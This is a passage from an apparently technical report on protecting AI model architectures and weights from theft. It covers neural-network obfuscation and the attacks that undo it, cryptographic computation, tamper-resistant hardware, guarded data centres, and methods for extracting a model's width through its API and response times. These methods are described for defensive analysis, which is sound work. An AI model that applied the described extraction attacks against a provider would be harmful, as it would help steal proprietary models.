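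The library still has to follow the real design to compute the right answer. A year later, *DynaMO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used this to defeat the group's own earlier tool. The attack monitors the library while it runs and records the weights as they load. To find the decoys, it makes one layer at a time pass its input through unchanged. If the model's answer stays the same, the layer is a decoy. The attack then identifies the real layers by comparing their inputs and outputs with those of known operations. It took 5 to 20 minutes per model and recovered 98.76 per cent of the weights and nearly all of the structure, with a similarity of 0.98.

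DynaMO, their improved defence, spreads the disguise over several layers. Suppose one layer multiplies a number by 0.5 and a later layer multiplies it by 6. DynaMO can change these weights to 2 and 1.5, which still multiply the number by 3 overall. Some decoy layers help correct for the changed weights, so bypassing them changes the answer. Against this defence, the same attack recovered 52.52 per cent of the original weights and a structure with a similarity of 0.58 to the original, and it identified almost none of the decoys. On a phone, the protected models ran about 1 per cent slower than unprotected ones.

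These results probably overstate the protection, because the attack was designed for the older tool. An attacker who knew how DynaMO worked could look for layers whose output is a constant multiple of their input. The altered weights still work together, so an attacker who copied everything, including the decoys, would have a working model. Mingyi Zhou and colleagues add that DynaMO may not stop side-channel attacks, since an obfuscated model uses the processor and memory much as the original does.

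*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents VeilNN, a newer scheme that gives each device a different version of the model. It is meant to stop attackers from opening one device and using its model to craft inputs that fool all the others. VeilNN splits, merges and adds layers, inserts groups of neurons whose effects cancel out, and slightly alters the weights. Of these changes, splitting layers altered the structure most.

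Misleading inputs made with one device's model fooled other devices 45.51 per cent of the time, while those made with the original model succeeded 80.03 per cent of the time. The altered models' performance on their original task differed from the original model's by 3.29 per cent on average. VeilNN also resisted several tools for extracting models in the researchers' own tests.

This partly addresses the problem that every copy of a product contains the same design. But each copy still contains a working network, and an attacker who buys several can look for what they have in common. To counter this, Zhang, Chen and colleagues vary the layers as well as the weights. They tested whether attacks transfer between devices, but not whether an expert could recognise a new design idea in one of the copies.

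### Disguising the execution pattern

Renaming a layer doesn't hide it from someone who measures its running time or memory traffic. *NeurObfuscator* (Li, He, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) therefore changes the work that the graphics chip does.

NeurObfuscator has eight ways to change the execution pattern without changing the answer. It can split a layer into two smaller ones, add a layer whose weights are all zero, or prevent the compiler from merging operations. It can also add a layer that copies the previous layer's output and applies ReLU again. This has no effect because ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and none are left after the first time. It wouldn't work with the smoother activation functions in many language models, because applying them twice gives a different result.

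A search program tries combinations of these changes and keeps those that cause a simulated attacker to make the most errors within a given time budget. For the image network ResNet-18, the attacker's reconstruction differed from the real layer sequence by 44 edits, while the model ran only 2 per cent slower. In another test, a convolution with 64 input and 128 output channels appeared to have 207 and 93.

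However, the search produced patterns that another program could learn. *NeuroUnlock* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2022) used the tool to obfuscate 2,000 random networks, then trained a model of the kind used to translate languages to turn the disguised layer sequences back into the originals. On 200 other networks, this reduced the error in the recovered sequences by 52 per cent on average.

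If the attack halved the error for ResNet-18, for example, the recovered architecture would still be 22 edits away from the original. But an attacker may not need the exact design. In the researchers' tests, a network rebuilt from the recovered architecture was 1.4 per cent less accurate than the original.

Ahmadi and colleagues propose choosing the number and type of changes at random, which made their attack's error 2.16 times as high. Adding random noise to the memory traffic was much less effective in an experiment they cite, where noise of 5 to 30 per cent raised an attacker's error rate only from 0.08 to 0.16 per layer.

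### Copying without understanding

None of these methods stops a thief from copying the obfuscated model and the software that runs it. The thief can put both into another app and use the model's answers without knowing which layers are decoys. The DeMistify tool described earlier reused models from phone apps in this way, and the review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* concludes that encryption and code obfuscation are not enough to prevent it.

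Obfuscation is therefore more useful for hiding a design idea than for protecting a working model. Even then, it has to resist attack for as long as the idea is valuable, and an attacker who has a copy can try every new tool on it.

### What theory rules out

An ideal obfuscator would turn any program into a "virtual black box". Someone holding the obfuscated code could learn only what they could learn by sending the program inputs and reading its outputs. In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program.

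To see why, imagine a program A that contains two secret numbers. It outputs the second number when given the first, and zero otherwise. Program B takes another program as its input, runs it on the first secret number, and reports whether the result is the second.

Someone who has the code of both programs can give A to B as input, and B will output yes. If A were replaced by a program that always outputs zero, B would output no. Obfuscating A makes no difference, because B can still run the obfuscated version. But someone who can only send inputs to A cannot tell it from the program that always outputs zero, unless they guess the first number. If that number has 128 binary digits, there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities.

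Barak and colleagues combined such pairs into single programs. As *Endogenous Interpretation* (2026) summarises the result, they constructed families of functions with a property that can be efficiently recovered from any implementation but not from inputs and outputs alone. The theorem therefore rules out a general method of black-box obfuscation, which would make every program reveal no more than its input-output behaviour. According to *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation* (2024), such obfuscation is still possible for some simple classes of functions, including those that respond to only one input, as a password check does.

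*The impossibility of obfuscation with auxiliary input or a universal simulator* (2014) extends the negative result to a broad class of functions when the attacker has some extra information, assuming a weaker kind of obfuscation exists. These results don't settle whether a particular neural network could be a virtual black box.

The weaker kind is indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same answer to every input, nobody should be able to tell efficiently which of them an obfuscated program came from. The theorem doesn't apply to this kind because it doesn't promise to hide anything that every equivalent program would reveal. *On Secure and Usable Program Obfuscation* (2017), a survey, mentions that one way to achieve it is to replace each program with a table of all its inputs and outputs. Programs that compute 2*x* + 1 and (*x* + 1)² − *x*² have the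 same table, so nobody can tell from the table which one the programmer wrote.

*On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) studies a related guarantee that an obfuscated program reveals no more than any other program of similar size that computes the same function. This could hide some architectural choices. For instance, grouped-query attention gives the same answers as ordinary attention in which groups of heads have identical key and value matrices. If both versions were padded to the same size, an indistinguishability obfuscator would hide which one the designer used.

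A lookup table for a language model would be impossibly large, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10⁵⁷⁶ possible prompts of 128 tokens. More efficient obfuscation methods exist in theory, but they work on circuits of single-bit operations, called gates, and add a huge amount of cryptography to each circuit. Mistral 7B needs about seven billion multiplications per token, which comes to about seven trillion gates at roughly 1,000 gates per multiplication. Practical demonstrations have been limited to toy programs. Even perfect obfuscation would not stop someone from copying the model and running it.

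### A layer split between two servers

In multiparty computation, several computers work out a result together, and each has access only to shares, which are random-looking pieces of the secret data.

The small layer from the beginning of the report has inputs 3 and 1. Its first output has weights 0.5 and −2, and its second has weights −1 and 1. The model's owner splits each weight into two numbers that add up to it, and sends one to each server:

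| | First output's weights | Second output's weights | Results for inputs 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server A | 7 and 4 | 2 and −5 | 25 and 1 |
| Server B | −6.5 and −6 | −3 and 6 | −25.5 and −3 |
| Sum | 0.5 and −2 | −1 and 1 | −0.5 and −2 |

Each server multiplies the inputs by its shares. Adding their results gives −0.5 and −2, the correct values before the biases are added. Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so a single share reveals nothing about the weight.

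If the inputs are secret too, the servers need help to multiply two shared numbers. Suppose they want to multiply the input 3 by the weight −1. Beforehand, they receive shares of two random numbers, say 4 and 6, and of their product, 24. They reveal only the differences between the real and random numbers, which are 3 − 4 = −1 and −1 − 6 = −7. The product they want is then

24 + (−1 × 6) + (−7 × 4) + (−1 × −7) = −3

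Each server can calculate its share of this sum, because every term contains at most one secret number. The differences don't reveal the input or the weight to someone who doesn't know the random numbers.

Activation functions are harder. The layer's second result is −2, which ReLU should replace with zero, but the servers hold it as two shares, 1 and −3. If each server applied ReLU to its own share, they would get 1 and 0, which add up to 1. They need a separate protocol for this step, commonly a garbled circuit, in which one server encrypts a small logic circuit and the other runs it without seeing the real values.

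The servers' shares must be kept apart, since anyone with both sets can add them and read the weights. A customer who hosted both servers in its own building could do this. For this reason, Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues, in *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware*, ran their system, Otak, on servers from Microsoft and Amazon. They also assume that both servers follow the protocol.

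### A layer under homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption needs only one server. In a toy version, the secret key is 101, and the owner encrypts a number by adding a random multiple of 101 to it. The second output's weights, −1 and 1, might become −1 + 505 = 504 and 1 + 202 = 203. The server multiplies them by the inputs:

(504 × 3) + (203 × 1) = 1,715

To decrypt this, the owner divides by 101 and keeps the remainder, 99. Remainders above 50 stand for negative numbers, so the answer is 99 − 101 = −2, as before. This toy scheme is easy to break. Real schemes also add small random errors. These errors grow with each operation, so long calculations need a compute-intensive step to shrink them.

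The server's result is encrypted, so someone with the key has to decrypt it. This is a serious problem when the model runs on a phone or in a car. If the device holds the key, the device's owner may be able to extract it and decrypt the weights. Otherwise, the device must contact the model's owner before it can use an answer, and loses most of the benefit of running the model locally.

In many systems that use homomorphic encryption, the user encrypts the input and the server runs a model that it can read. This protects the user's data but does not keep the model secret from the server.

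### What the servers still know

In both examples, the weights are hidden from the servers, but the instructions the servers run still reveal that a two-by-two grid is being multiplied by a list of two numbers, and which activation function comes next. The servers couldn't carry out the calculation without this information.

Standard protocols treat the architecture as public. Otak keeps the model's parameters and the user's input secret. The owner uploads shares of each layer's matrix. These shares have the same dimensions as the matrix, so they reveal as much about the architecture as the sizes in an ordinary weight file do.

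The masked calculations in the previous section had the same limitation. Better cryptography fixes the weaknesses in the masked weights that Hanyi Zhou and colleagues exploited, but it does not remove this limitation.

### What encrypted computation costs

Nawaz and colleagues report that leading two-server systems before theirs sent over 6 gigabytes between the servers to classify a single image with ResNet-32, a tiny network that usually has about half a million weights. By comparison, they cite a TEE-based system with less than 20 per cent overhead.

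Otak cost 5.4 to 385 times less than earlier two-server systems, counting both computing and network charges. Its ReLU protocol sends about 460 times less data than garbled circuits. It still needs some trusted hardware, because it relies on TEEs to prepare some of the random numbers. It can spread this work over TEEs from three manufacturers, so breaking into one TEE does not reveal the secrets.

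These measurements date from about 2020 and don't include language models, but they allow a rough estimate. ResNet-32 applies ReLU about 300,000 times per image. Mistral 7B applies its activation function 14,336 times in each of 32 layers, or about 459,000 times per token. If activation functions account for nearly all of the 6 gigabytes, and each application requires the same amount of data in both models, garbled circuits would require sending about 9 gigabytes per token, or 2.7 terabytes for a 300-token answer. Otak's reduction would bring this down to about 20 megabytes per token.

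The actual overhead could be well outside this range. Mistral's activation function is more complicated than ReLU, attention adds other difficult operations, and newer protocols may be more efficient. The shares also take more memory than the weights. At eight bytes per share, each server would need 58 gigabytes for Mistral 7B, compared with 14.5 for the ordinary model.

Homomorphic encryption avoids most of the communication but makes the calculations much slower. Nawaz and colleagues write that Glyph, a system from about the same time, needs 2ⁿ encrypted operations to apply a non-linear function to an *n*-bit number. For eight-bit numbers, that is 256 operations per use of the function, or about 117 million per token for Mistral's activation functions. Even at a millisecond per operation, one processor core would need more than 32 hours per token. Other systems replace these functions with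 simple polynomials, which are faster to compute under encryption but only approximate the original model.

Engineers also use garbled circuits to protect small devices against attacks that measure their power use and radio emissions. *MACPruning* (2025) notes that this works against weight theft but has significant implementation overhead.

### Hiding the architecture as well

An owner can disguise the layer sizes with padding, for example by putting the two-by-two layer in a four-by-four grid and filling the empty places with zeros. The shares of a zero look as random as any others, so the servers can't tell which part is real. They would do 16 multiplications instead of 4.

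Padding all seven matrices in each layer of Mistral 7B to the size of the largest would multiply the number of weights by about 1.9. To hide the number of layers, the owner could add 32 more with all their weights set to zero. A transformer adds each layer's result to that layer's input, so these extra layers would not change the model's output. With both changes, the model would have about 3.8 times as many weights in its layers.

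The servers would still know that the model was a transformer. The owner could hide the choice of activation function by having the servers calculate several and multiply each result by a secret number, which is 1 for the real function and 0 for the others. This hides a choice between known options, but it can't hide a new operation, because the servers would have to know how to perform it.

A universal circuit, which is a fixed circuit that takes a description of another circuit as input and runs that circuit, avoids this problem. The owner encrypts the description, and the host learns only the maximum size of the hidden design. A universal circuit for *n* gates needs a number of gates proportional to *n* log *n*. For the seven trillion gates in the estimate above, the logarithm is about 43, so hiding the architecture this way would multiply the work by roughly 43 times a small constant,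 on top of the overhead of encrypted computation. For a large language model, buying the servers and guarding the building would almost certainly be cheaper for the owner.

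## Tamper-resistant hardware and guarded sites

Today's trusted execution environments (TEEs) keep a model secret from a server's administrator, but not from someone who can fit a device between the processor and its memory. To stop such an attacker, the model's owner can seal the hardware in a casing that detects intrusion, or keep it in a building the attacker can't enter.

### Resistance, evidence and response

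Tamper resistance makes a device hard to open, for example with a steel case or a layer of hard resin over the chips. Tamper evidence makes an intrusion visible afterwards, for example with a seal that tears. A device with tamper response detects the intrusion and erases its secrets or destroys itself, an option that *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) mentions.

Tamper evidence does little to protect a secret architecture. A supplier that finds a torn seal at its yearly inspection can sue the customer and stop sending new models, but the customer already has the design. Tamper resistance delays the attack, though a customer who owns the machine has plenty of time. Tamper response can protect the design even if the attacker eventually gets in, provided the device finishes erasing first.

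Tamper evidence is more useful against an attacker who would have to open many devices than against someone stealing a design, who needs to open only one. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose sealed AI chips that would let developers prove to outsiders what they use their chips for. They consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking past use, because a developer could hardly open a large number of devices unnoticed.

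### How a hardware security module protects its keys

A hardware security module (HSM) is a sealed device that uses secret keys without releasing them. A bank's computer can send it a document and get back a signature, but cannot make it reveal the signing key.

*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes how such modules detect intrusion. Early modules had a mesh of fine conductors in their walls, and a circuit constantly measured the mesh's resistance. If a drill cut a conductor, the resistance changed and the module erased its keys. The circuit had to keep running when the module was unplugged, so it needed a battery, which shortened the module's life.

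Modules can also contain sensors for other kinds of attack. Petrie and Aarne list sensors for radiation, lasers, voltage glitches, temperature and the rate of temperature change. Extreme cold is a danger because it makes memory keep its contents longer without power.

A newer kind of enclosure needs no battery because it doesn't store its main key. Every mesh comes out of the factory slightly different, so the module can measure its mesh each time it starts and calculate the key from the result. Engineers call an object used this way a physically unclonable function (PUF). Drilling through the mesh changes the measurements, so the module calculates the wrong key and can't decrypt its other secrets.

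But temperature also changes the measurements. Suppose one part of the mesh gives a reading of 7.2, which the module rounds to 7. On a hot day the reading rises to 7.4, which still rounds to 7. A drill hole lowers it to 6.1, which rounds to 6 and produces the wrong key. A very fine needle, though, might lower it only to 6.8, which rounds to 7, so the module would not detect the hole. Real enclosures combine many readings and use error-correcting codes instead of simple rounding, but they still have to tolerate temperature changes and detect small holes.

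A PUF also protects a running module less well than one that is switched off. Petrie and Aarne estimate that calculating the key can take seconds. A circuit that constantly monitors the mesh can respond in about a millisecond, so they suggest combining a PUF with such a circuit.

### What the FIPS 140-3 levels require

FIPS 140-3 is the United States government's standard for cryptographic modules, issued by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An overview by the security-testing company atsec (2019) gives these physical requirements:

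- Level 1: production-grade components.
- Level 2: tamper evidence and an opaque cover or enclosure.
- Level 3: a strong enclosure or coating, protection against direct probing, and tamper response when someone opens a cover or door.
- Level 4: tamper detection and response around the whole module, protection against abnormal conditions such as extreme voltages and temperatures, and defences against fault injection (deliberately causing errors).

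A level 3 module has to respond when someone removes its lid, but not necessarily when someone drills through its wall. *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments*, by the HSM vendor Utimaco, describes level 4 as the only level designed for places where physical security cannot be guaranteed. A customer's server room is one such place if the customer might try to steal what the module protects.

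The standard covers power and radio side channels separately from physical security, so a strong casing doesn't necessarily hide what the chip gives off.

Petrie and Aarne found only four products certified at the highest level in April 2025, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though someone had broken an older IBM module. This record is encouraging, but manufacturers reveal little about their defences, so outsiders can't examine them properly. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) attributes the small amount of published research partly to this secrecy. One attack it cites used needles to defeat the tamper detection of electronic payment systems.

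### From a small module to a rack

An AI model could in principle run inside a similar casing that let only its answers out. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the overview of Petrie and Aarne's proposal, describes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with its memory and a small supervising processor. If someone tampered with the enclosure, it would wipe all secret information on both chips, including the key used to sign statements about the hardware. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The trigger would be self-contained, so nobody could set it off remotely.

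An HSM can erase its keys almost instantly because they are small. A model's owner can make the stored weights unreadable just as quickly by keeping them encrypted and erasing only the key. But the copy in the accelerator's working memory is unencrypted on chips such as NVIDIA's H100, so the enclosure has to erase that too. The H100 can move about 3 terabytes per second to and from its memory, according to Petrie and Aarne. At that speed, overwriting all 80 gigabytes would take about 27 milliseconds, which is probably fast enough to finish before someone drilling into the enclosure could reach the memory.

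Incomplete erasure would protect the weights much better than the architecture. If 0.1 per cent of the memory survived, the thief would have 80 megabytes, a useless fragment of a large model's weights. But Mistral 7B's configuration file would fit into that space more than 100,000 times. The enclosure should therefore erase the configuration and the code first.

Heat is the most obvious obstacle to sealing AI hardware. NVIDIA's B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the chips alone in a rack of 72 would give off up to 86 kilowatts. A casing between the chip and its cooler must be very thin and conduct heat well. A larger casing must release heat while keeping probes out. Petrie and Aarne suggest blowing air through metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path into the casing, or keeping the cooling liquid in a closed loop that passes its heat to a second loop at the casing wall.

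Repairs are also a problem, because a casing is safest if nobody ever opens it. If each accelerator has a 5 per cent chance of failing in a given year, a casing with 72 of them has a more than 97 per cent chance of containing at least one failure that year. The manufacturer could include spare accelerators, which is easier in NVIDIA's 72-chip rack than in Google's systems, where the chips form a grid and one failure disrupts the network.

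A large casing also needs a way to monitor the space inside it. One option is to send radio waves through that space and measure the reflections, which change when someone inserts a probe. *Anti-Tamper Radio* cites an experiment that showed this was feasible in a running server. Petrie and Aarne caution that the prototype they cite was tested only with metal probes.

Despite these problems, Petrie and Aarne expect large enclosures to be quicker to develop than small ones, since the design doesn't have to fit a particular chip so closely. But an attacker who breaks into a large enclosure gets access to every chip inside. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

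*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that AI chips have a useful life of only about three years, which limits the effect of an attack on any one generation. This argument is weaker for architecture, because a design idea can stay valuable longer. The owner has to make sure discarded machines contain neither the design nor a key to it.

A model owner can't yet rely on ordinary AI chips to resist physical attack. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit industry group, calls for tamper protection around the processor cores and memory where data are unencrypted. It also notes that new hardware security features take years to develop.

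### What guards add to a TEE

The largest enclosure Petrie and Aarne mention is an entire data centre. Its walls serve the same purpose as the casing of a small module, and guards, rather than a circuit, respond to intrusions.

If the servers in a guarded building have no TEE, an administrator can log in, possibly from home, and copy the running model from memory without the guards seeing anything unusual. A TEE prevents the administrator from simply copying the memory, but if the server is unguarded, whoever has the machine can install an interposer, as in the TEE.fail attack.

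If a model runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE) at a guarded site, a thief has to find a flaw in the TEE's software or get equipment into the room. This protects the model much better from individual employees than from the company that runs the site, because the company controls both the room and the administrator accounts.

Under the strict guarding that Thiergart and colleagues describe, everyone enters the protected rooms through a small lobby with two interlocking doors, which stops a stranger from following an employee in. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and everyone else, including a vendor's technician, needs an escort. The rooms have motion sensors and intrusion alarms. If protected material is outside approved safes, guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes. An intruder might need less time than that to fit an interposer, so keeping intruders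 out of the room matters more than catching them there.

Guards also keep measuring probes away from the chips, which a TEE does not do. Thiergart and colleagues propose guarded rooms with radio shielding and filtered power supplies, because some electromagnetic signals may be readable from outside.

One measure, a physical limit on how much data can leave the area where the weights are, protects only the weights. It is meant to stop anyone from copying them even if other defences fail, but an architecture is small enough to leak within the limit.

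### RAND's levels and the cost of physical security

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues match each of their five security levels for algorithmic insights to a type of adversary. Their benchmarks, published by RAND in July 2026, add to the measures for protecting weights at the same level, and each level includes those below it:

| Level | Most capable adversary it is meant to stop | Main physical measures it adds |
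|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with several days and $1,000 | None |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and $10,000 | Safe disposal of old hardware and documents |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Blocked views through windows, clear desks, inspection of sensitive devices for hidden hardware |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and state support | Tamper sensors on server racks, radio shielding, perimeter alarms, soundproof rooms, two-person access, searches at exits |
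| 5 | 1,000 specialists with years, $1 billion and state support | Isolated facilities built to the American standard for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence |

The benchmarks come from expert judgement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a system at any of the first four levels would probably stop its adversary, or most of that adversary's operations. For level 5, they say only that one could plausibly claim this.

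The rack sensors at level 4 detect movement or an opened door and alert a central security team. Unlike an HSM, the rack doesn't erase anything by itself, so the sensors help only if that team is on the owner's side.

The radio shielding is a metal enclosure around sensitive equipment, such as key servers and training clusters, or around a whole meeting room. It weakens the signals that computers give off and blocks hidden transmitters. Under the two-person rule, no one can access the most sensitive insights alone.

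At level 5, the computers that hold the most protected insights have no connection to the outside world. Building and accrediting the facilities can take years and may require government help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise developers that expect to need this protection to start planning early.

The experts who were consulted disagreed about whether advanced physical measures are worth the money. Some with a background in traditional cybersecurity questioned the need for soundproofing, shielded facilities and defences against side channels. Most of those from the intelligence community considered these measures essential for defending against states. On costly measures in general, few disputed the high cost or the need for strong security, but opinions differed on whether the benefits justified the cost for a particular organisation.

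Part of the disagreement may come from the adversaries each group is used to. The level 3 benchmark uses few physical measures to protect insights against criminals or industrial spies. But an interposer can now cost under $1,000, which even the level 1 adversary can afford. That adversary's main problem is getting into the room and controlling the server, so locks, separation of duties and two-person access are easier to justify than expensive shielding. There is little public evidence of how well shielding would protect a large language model in a data centre.

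### A data centre built around one purpose

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a more radical approach. Its data centres would only run finished models and are meant to protect them at level 5. The design covers a model's algorithms as well as its weights and users' data.

The data centre consists of strictly separated parts, so that breaking into one doesn't give access to the rest. Data diodes, links that can carry data in only one direction, provide some of this separation. A diode can be an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. An attacker who takes over the receiving computer can't use the link to send anything back, because its end has no transmitter.

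Engineers have formally verified the protocols for moving data between the parts, meaning they have proved mathematically that the protocols meet their specification. Such proofs are much easier for small systems, so the design has as few features as possible. A proof covers only what the specification describes. If the specification doesn't mention timing, for example, the system could still leak information that way.

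A data centre that answers questions must send the answers out, and an attacker could leak a model's architecture through the same channel. An attacker who altered the software to hide one byte in each answer could leak Mistral 7B's configuration file in 582 answers. Fixed software should make such changes much harder, although RAND lists it among the operational constraints.

The other constraints are limited connectivity and restricted physical access. RAND says these constraints make the design less widely applicable, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company could hardly run a popular chatbot this way. Fixed software would also be inconvenient for a developer that often changes its architecture.

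*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) reached similar conclusions in a planning exercise for protecting an AI data centre from a state. The design has no networking, fixed software and as few people on site as possible, and users have to accept delays and interruptions. Comer and Young also concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre can improve its security only to a limited extent.

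RAND says that developers can build secure inference data centres today with proven technologies. But it recommends starting with detailed design and prototypes, so the complete system probably still needs testing.

### A phone, a car, a server room and a data centre

The value of these measures depends heavily on who controls the place where the model runs:

| Measure | Phone | Car | Customer's server room | Developer's data centre |
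|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE | Feasible, usually with little memory | Feasible | Feasible | Feasible |
| Tamper response for keys | Feasible in a small chip | Feasible | Feasible with an HSM | Feasible with an HSM |
| Tamper response around the accelerator | Impractical | Possible, but false alarms are dangerous | Promising, but still being developed | Less necessary if the guards are reliable |
| Radio shielding | Impractical, and the owner could remove it | Useful only inside a sealed casing | Feasible if the customer cooperates | Feasible |
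| Guards and two-person access | Not feasible | Not feasible | Only as reliable as whoever employs the guards | Feasible |

A phone has little room for a protective casing. People also drop phones and have them repaired, so sensitive tamper detectors would cause many false alarms. A maker can seal a small chip that stores keys, but the model has to run on a larger, unsealed chip that the phone's owner can attack. A TEE can stop many attackers, but the developer can't count on keeping an architecture secret once the model is on millions of phones.

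A car has more space, more power and a large battery to keep sensors running. Its maker can also buy some ready-made protection. AMD's *Physical Security* describes a component for embedded chips that monitors the debugging port and can erase a key, but leaves coatings and enclosures to the device maker.

Tamper response could have made the attack on Tesla's Autopilot computer much harder. About one voltage glitch in 206 succeeded in the measured series. If the computer had detected every failed glitch and erased its keys after the first one, the attackers would have used up about 206 computers for each success. But a car's voltage and temperature vary a lot in normal use, which could trigger a false alarm and disable driver assistance on a motorway. To prevent this, the computer would have to erase the model only while the car was parked, or switch to a simpler system that could bring the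 car safely to a stop.

In a customer's server room, the supplier can require a TEE, attach seals and inspect the machines. It can also insist on a locked cage with the supplier's own cameras and staff, though probably few customers would accept this. Petrie and Aarne suggest having each accelerator regularly report that it is intact and investigating any that stop. This requires an outside connection, which some customers don't allow.

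A level 4 HSM is a sensible place to keep the model's key at a site without a connection. The customer would find it very hard to extract the key by opening the module. But the module still has to release the key to a server that passes its checks, so someone could obtain the key by forging an attestation. A sealed accelerator that kept the model inside from the start would solve this problem, so the new enclosures would help most in customers' server rooms.

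Developers can use all of RAND's physical measures in their own data centres, because they can choose the building, the guards and the technicians. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) notes that these sites concentrate an unprecedented amount of value. This concentration attracts spies, but it also lets one set of walls and guards protect a lot of equipment.

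Standards for such sites are still at an early stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), an initial public draft from July, offers basic recommendations. Thiergart and colleagues leave some of their building requirements open, depending on whether the developer mainly wants to protect weights and keys or also wants to prevent sabotage and the theft of algorithms. A developer with a secret architecture should decide this before construction, because adding shielding and new walls to a finished building is expensive.

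## Leaks that physical security does not stop

Even a perfectly sealed machine has to send out answers, and customers can learn something about the model by studying them. The people who designed the model also know how it works, and sealing the hardware does not stop them from telling others.

### Finding a model's width from its answers

In the earlier example, Mistral 7B's last layer turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a score for each of 32,000 tokens. The length of that list is the model's width. The layer computes *z* = *Wh*, where *h* is the list, *W* is the output matrix and *z* is the scores.

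Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that a customer can work out the width from the scores. Take a toy model with four tokens and a width of two, whose output matrix has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). If three prompts produce the lists (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 5), the scores are:

| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
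| Prompt 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Prompt 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Prompt 3 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The customer sees only this table. The third row is twice the first plus the second, and the scores for any further prompt would also be a combination of the first two rows. The table never has more than two independent rows, so the width is two.

Real scores contain rounding errors, so no row is an exact combination of others. The attacker instead calculates singular values, which measure how much the rows vary in each independent direction, and looks for a sharp drop. For Pythia 1.4B, a public model with a width of 2,048, the drop came within one place of the 2,048th value.

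Commercial services did not provide complete lists of scores. OpenAI's interface gave log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) for only the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens to steer what the model writes. If the likeliest token has a score of 10 and another has 3, a customer can add 20 to the second, raising it to 23 and putting it in the top five. Converting scores to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from all of them, so the customer still sees a difference of 13. Subtracting the added 20 shows that the second token's original score is 7 below the first's. Repeating this for other tokens, four at a time, gives the attacker the scores they need.

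OpenAI allowed Carlini and colleagues to test five of its models, and confirmed that the widths they found were all correct. Finding the width cost $1 for ada (1,024), $2 for babbage (2,048), and $200 and $800 for two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo. They also recovered the last layer's weights for ada and babbage, for $4 and $12, though in a mathematically scrambled form. They see no obvious way to reach the earlier layers, because those layers are not linear.

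*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) reports that the width of gpt-3.5-turbo can be recovered through its API, but withholds the number at OpenAI's request. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) described the same leak at about the same time and estimated the width at about 4,096.

Learning more than the width from the scores soon takes a very large number of requests. Many models rescale the final list to a fixed length, which confines the scores to a kind of stretched sphere. According to *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026), the best known method for finding the exact shape of this sphere takes a number of requests that grows with the cube of the width. For a width of 4,096, the cube is about 69 billion.

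### Attacks on restricted services

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggested several ways to do this. Preventing customers from combining biases with log-probabilities makes the attack about ten times as expensive. A provider can also make the model's width appear larger by adding extra columns to the output matrix and feeding them random noise. This made GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024.

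*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial services now give no more than the log-probability of the chosen token and don't accept biases. The paper's attack, NightVision, works within these limits. It sends the model strange strings, such as mixtures of emoji and Braille, so that almost any token might come next. It repeats each prompt up to a million times and collects the tokens that appear after nearly all the prompts. This gives a table like the one above, with enough columns to estimate the width.

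On 32 public models, the estimates were off by 23 per cent on average, and four were exactly right. With an error of that size, a true value of 4,096 would be estimated as about 3,150 or 5,040. The attack typically needed about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at a dollar per million. With 20,000 prompts and a million repetitions of each, it would take 20 billion requests. At a thousand requests per second, that would take more than seven months, which would give a provider plenty of time to notice.

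Many services may not provide even the single log-probability that NightVision needs. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) reports that in October 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still offered log-probabilities, and only for a few models.

### What response times reveal

Providers can stop giving out probabilities, but customers can still time the replies. *Mirage* (2026), a paper on timing leaks, explains that customers can measure the wait for the first token and the gaps between later ones. Most of the first wait is spent on queueing and processing the prompt.

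With a very long prompt, most of the processing is attention. If the prompt is twice as long, attention has about four times as many pairs of tokens to compare. Ellis and colleagues approximate the time, *T*, as

*T* = *βLℓ*²*d* + *α*

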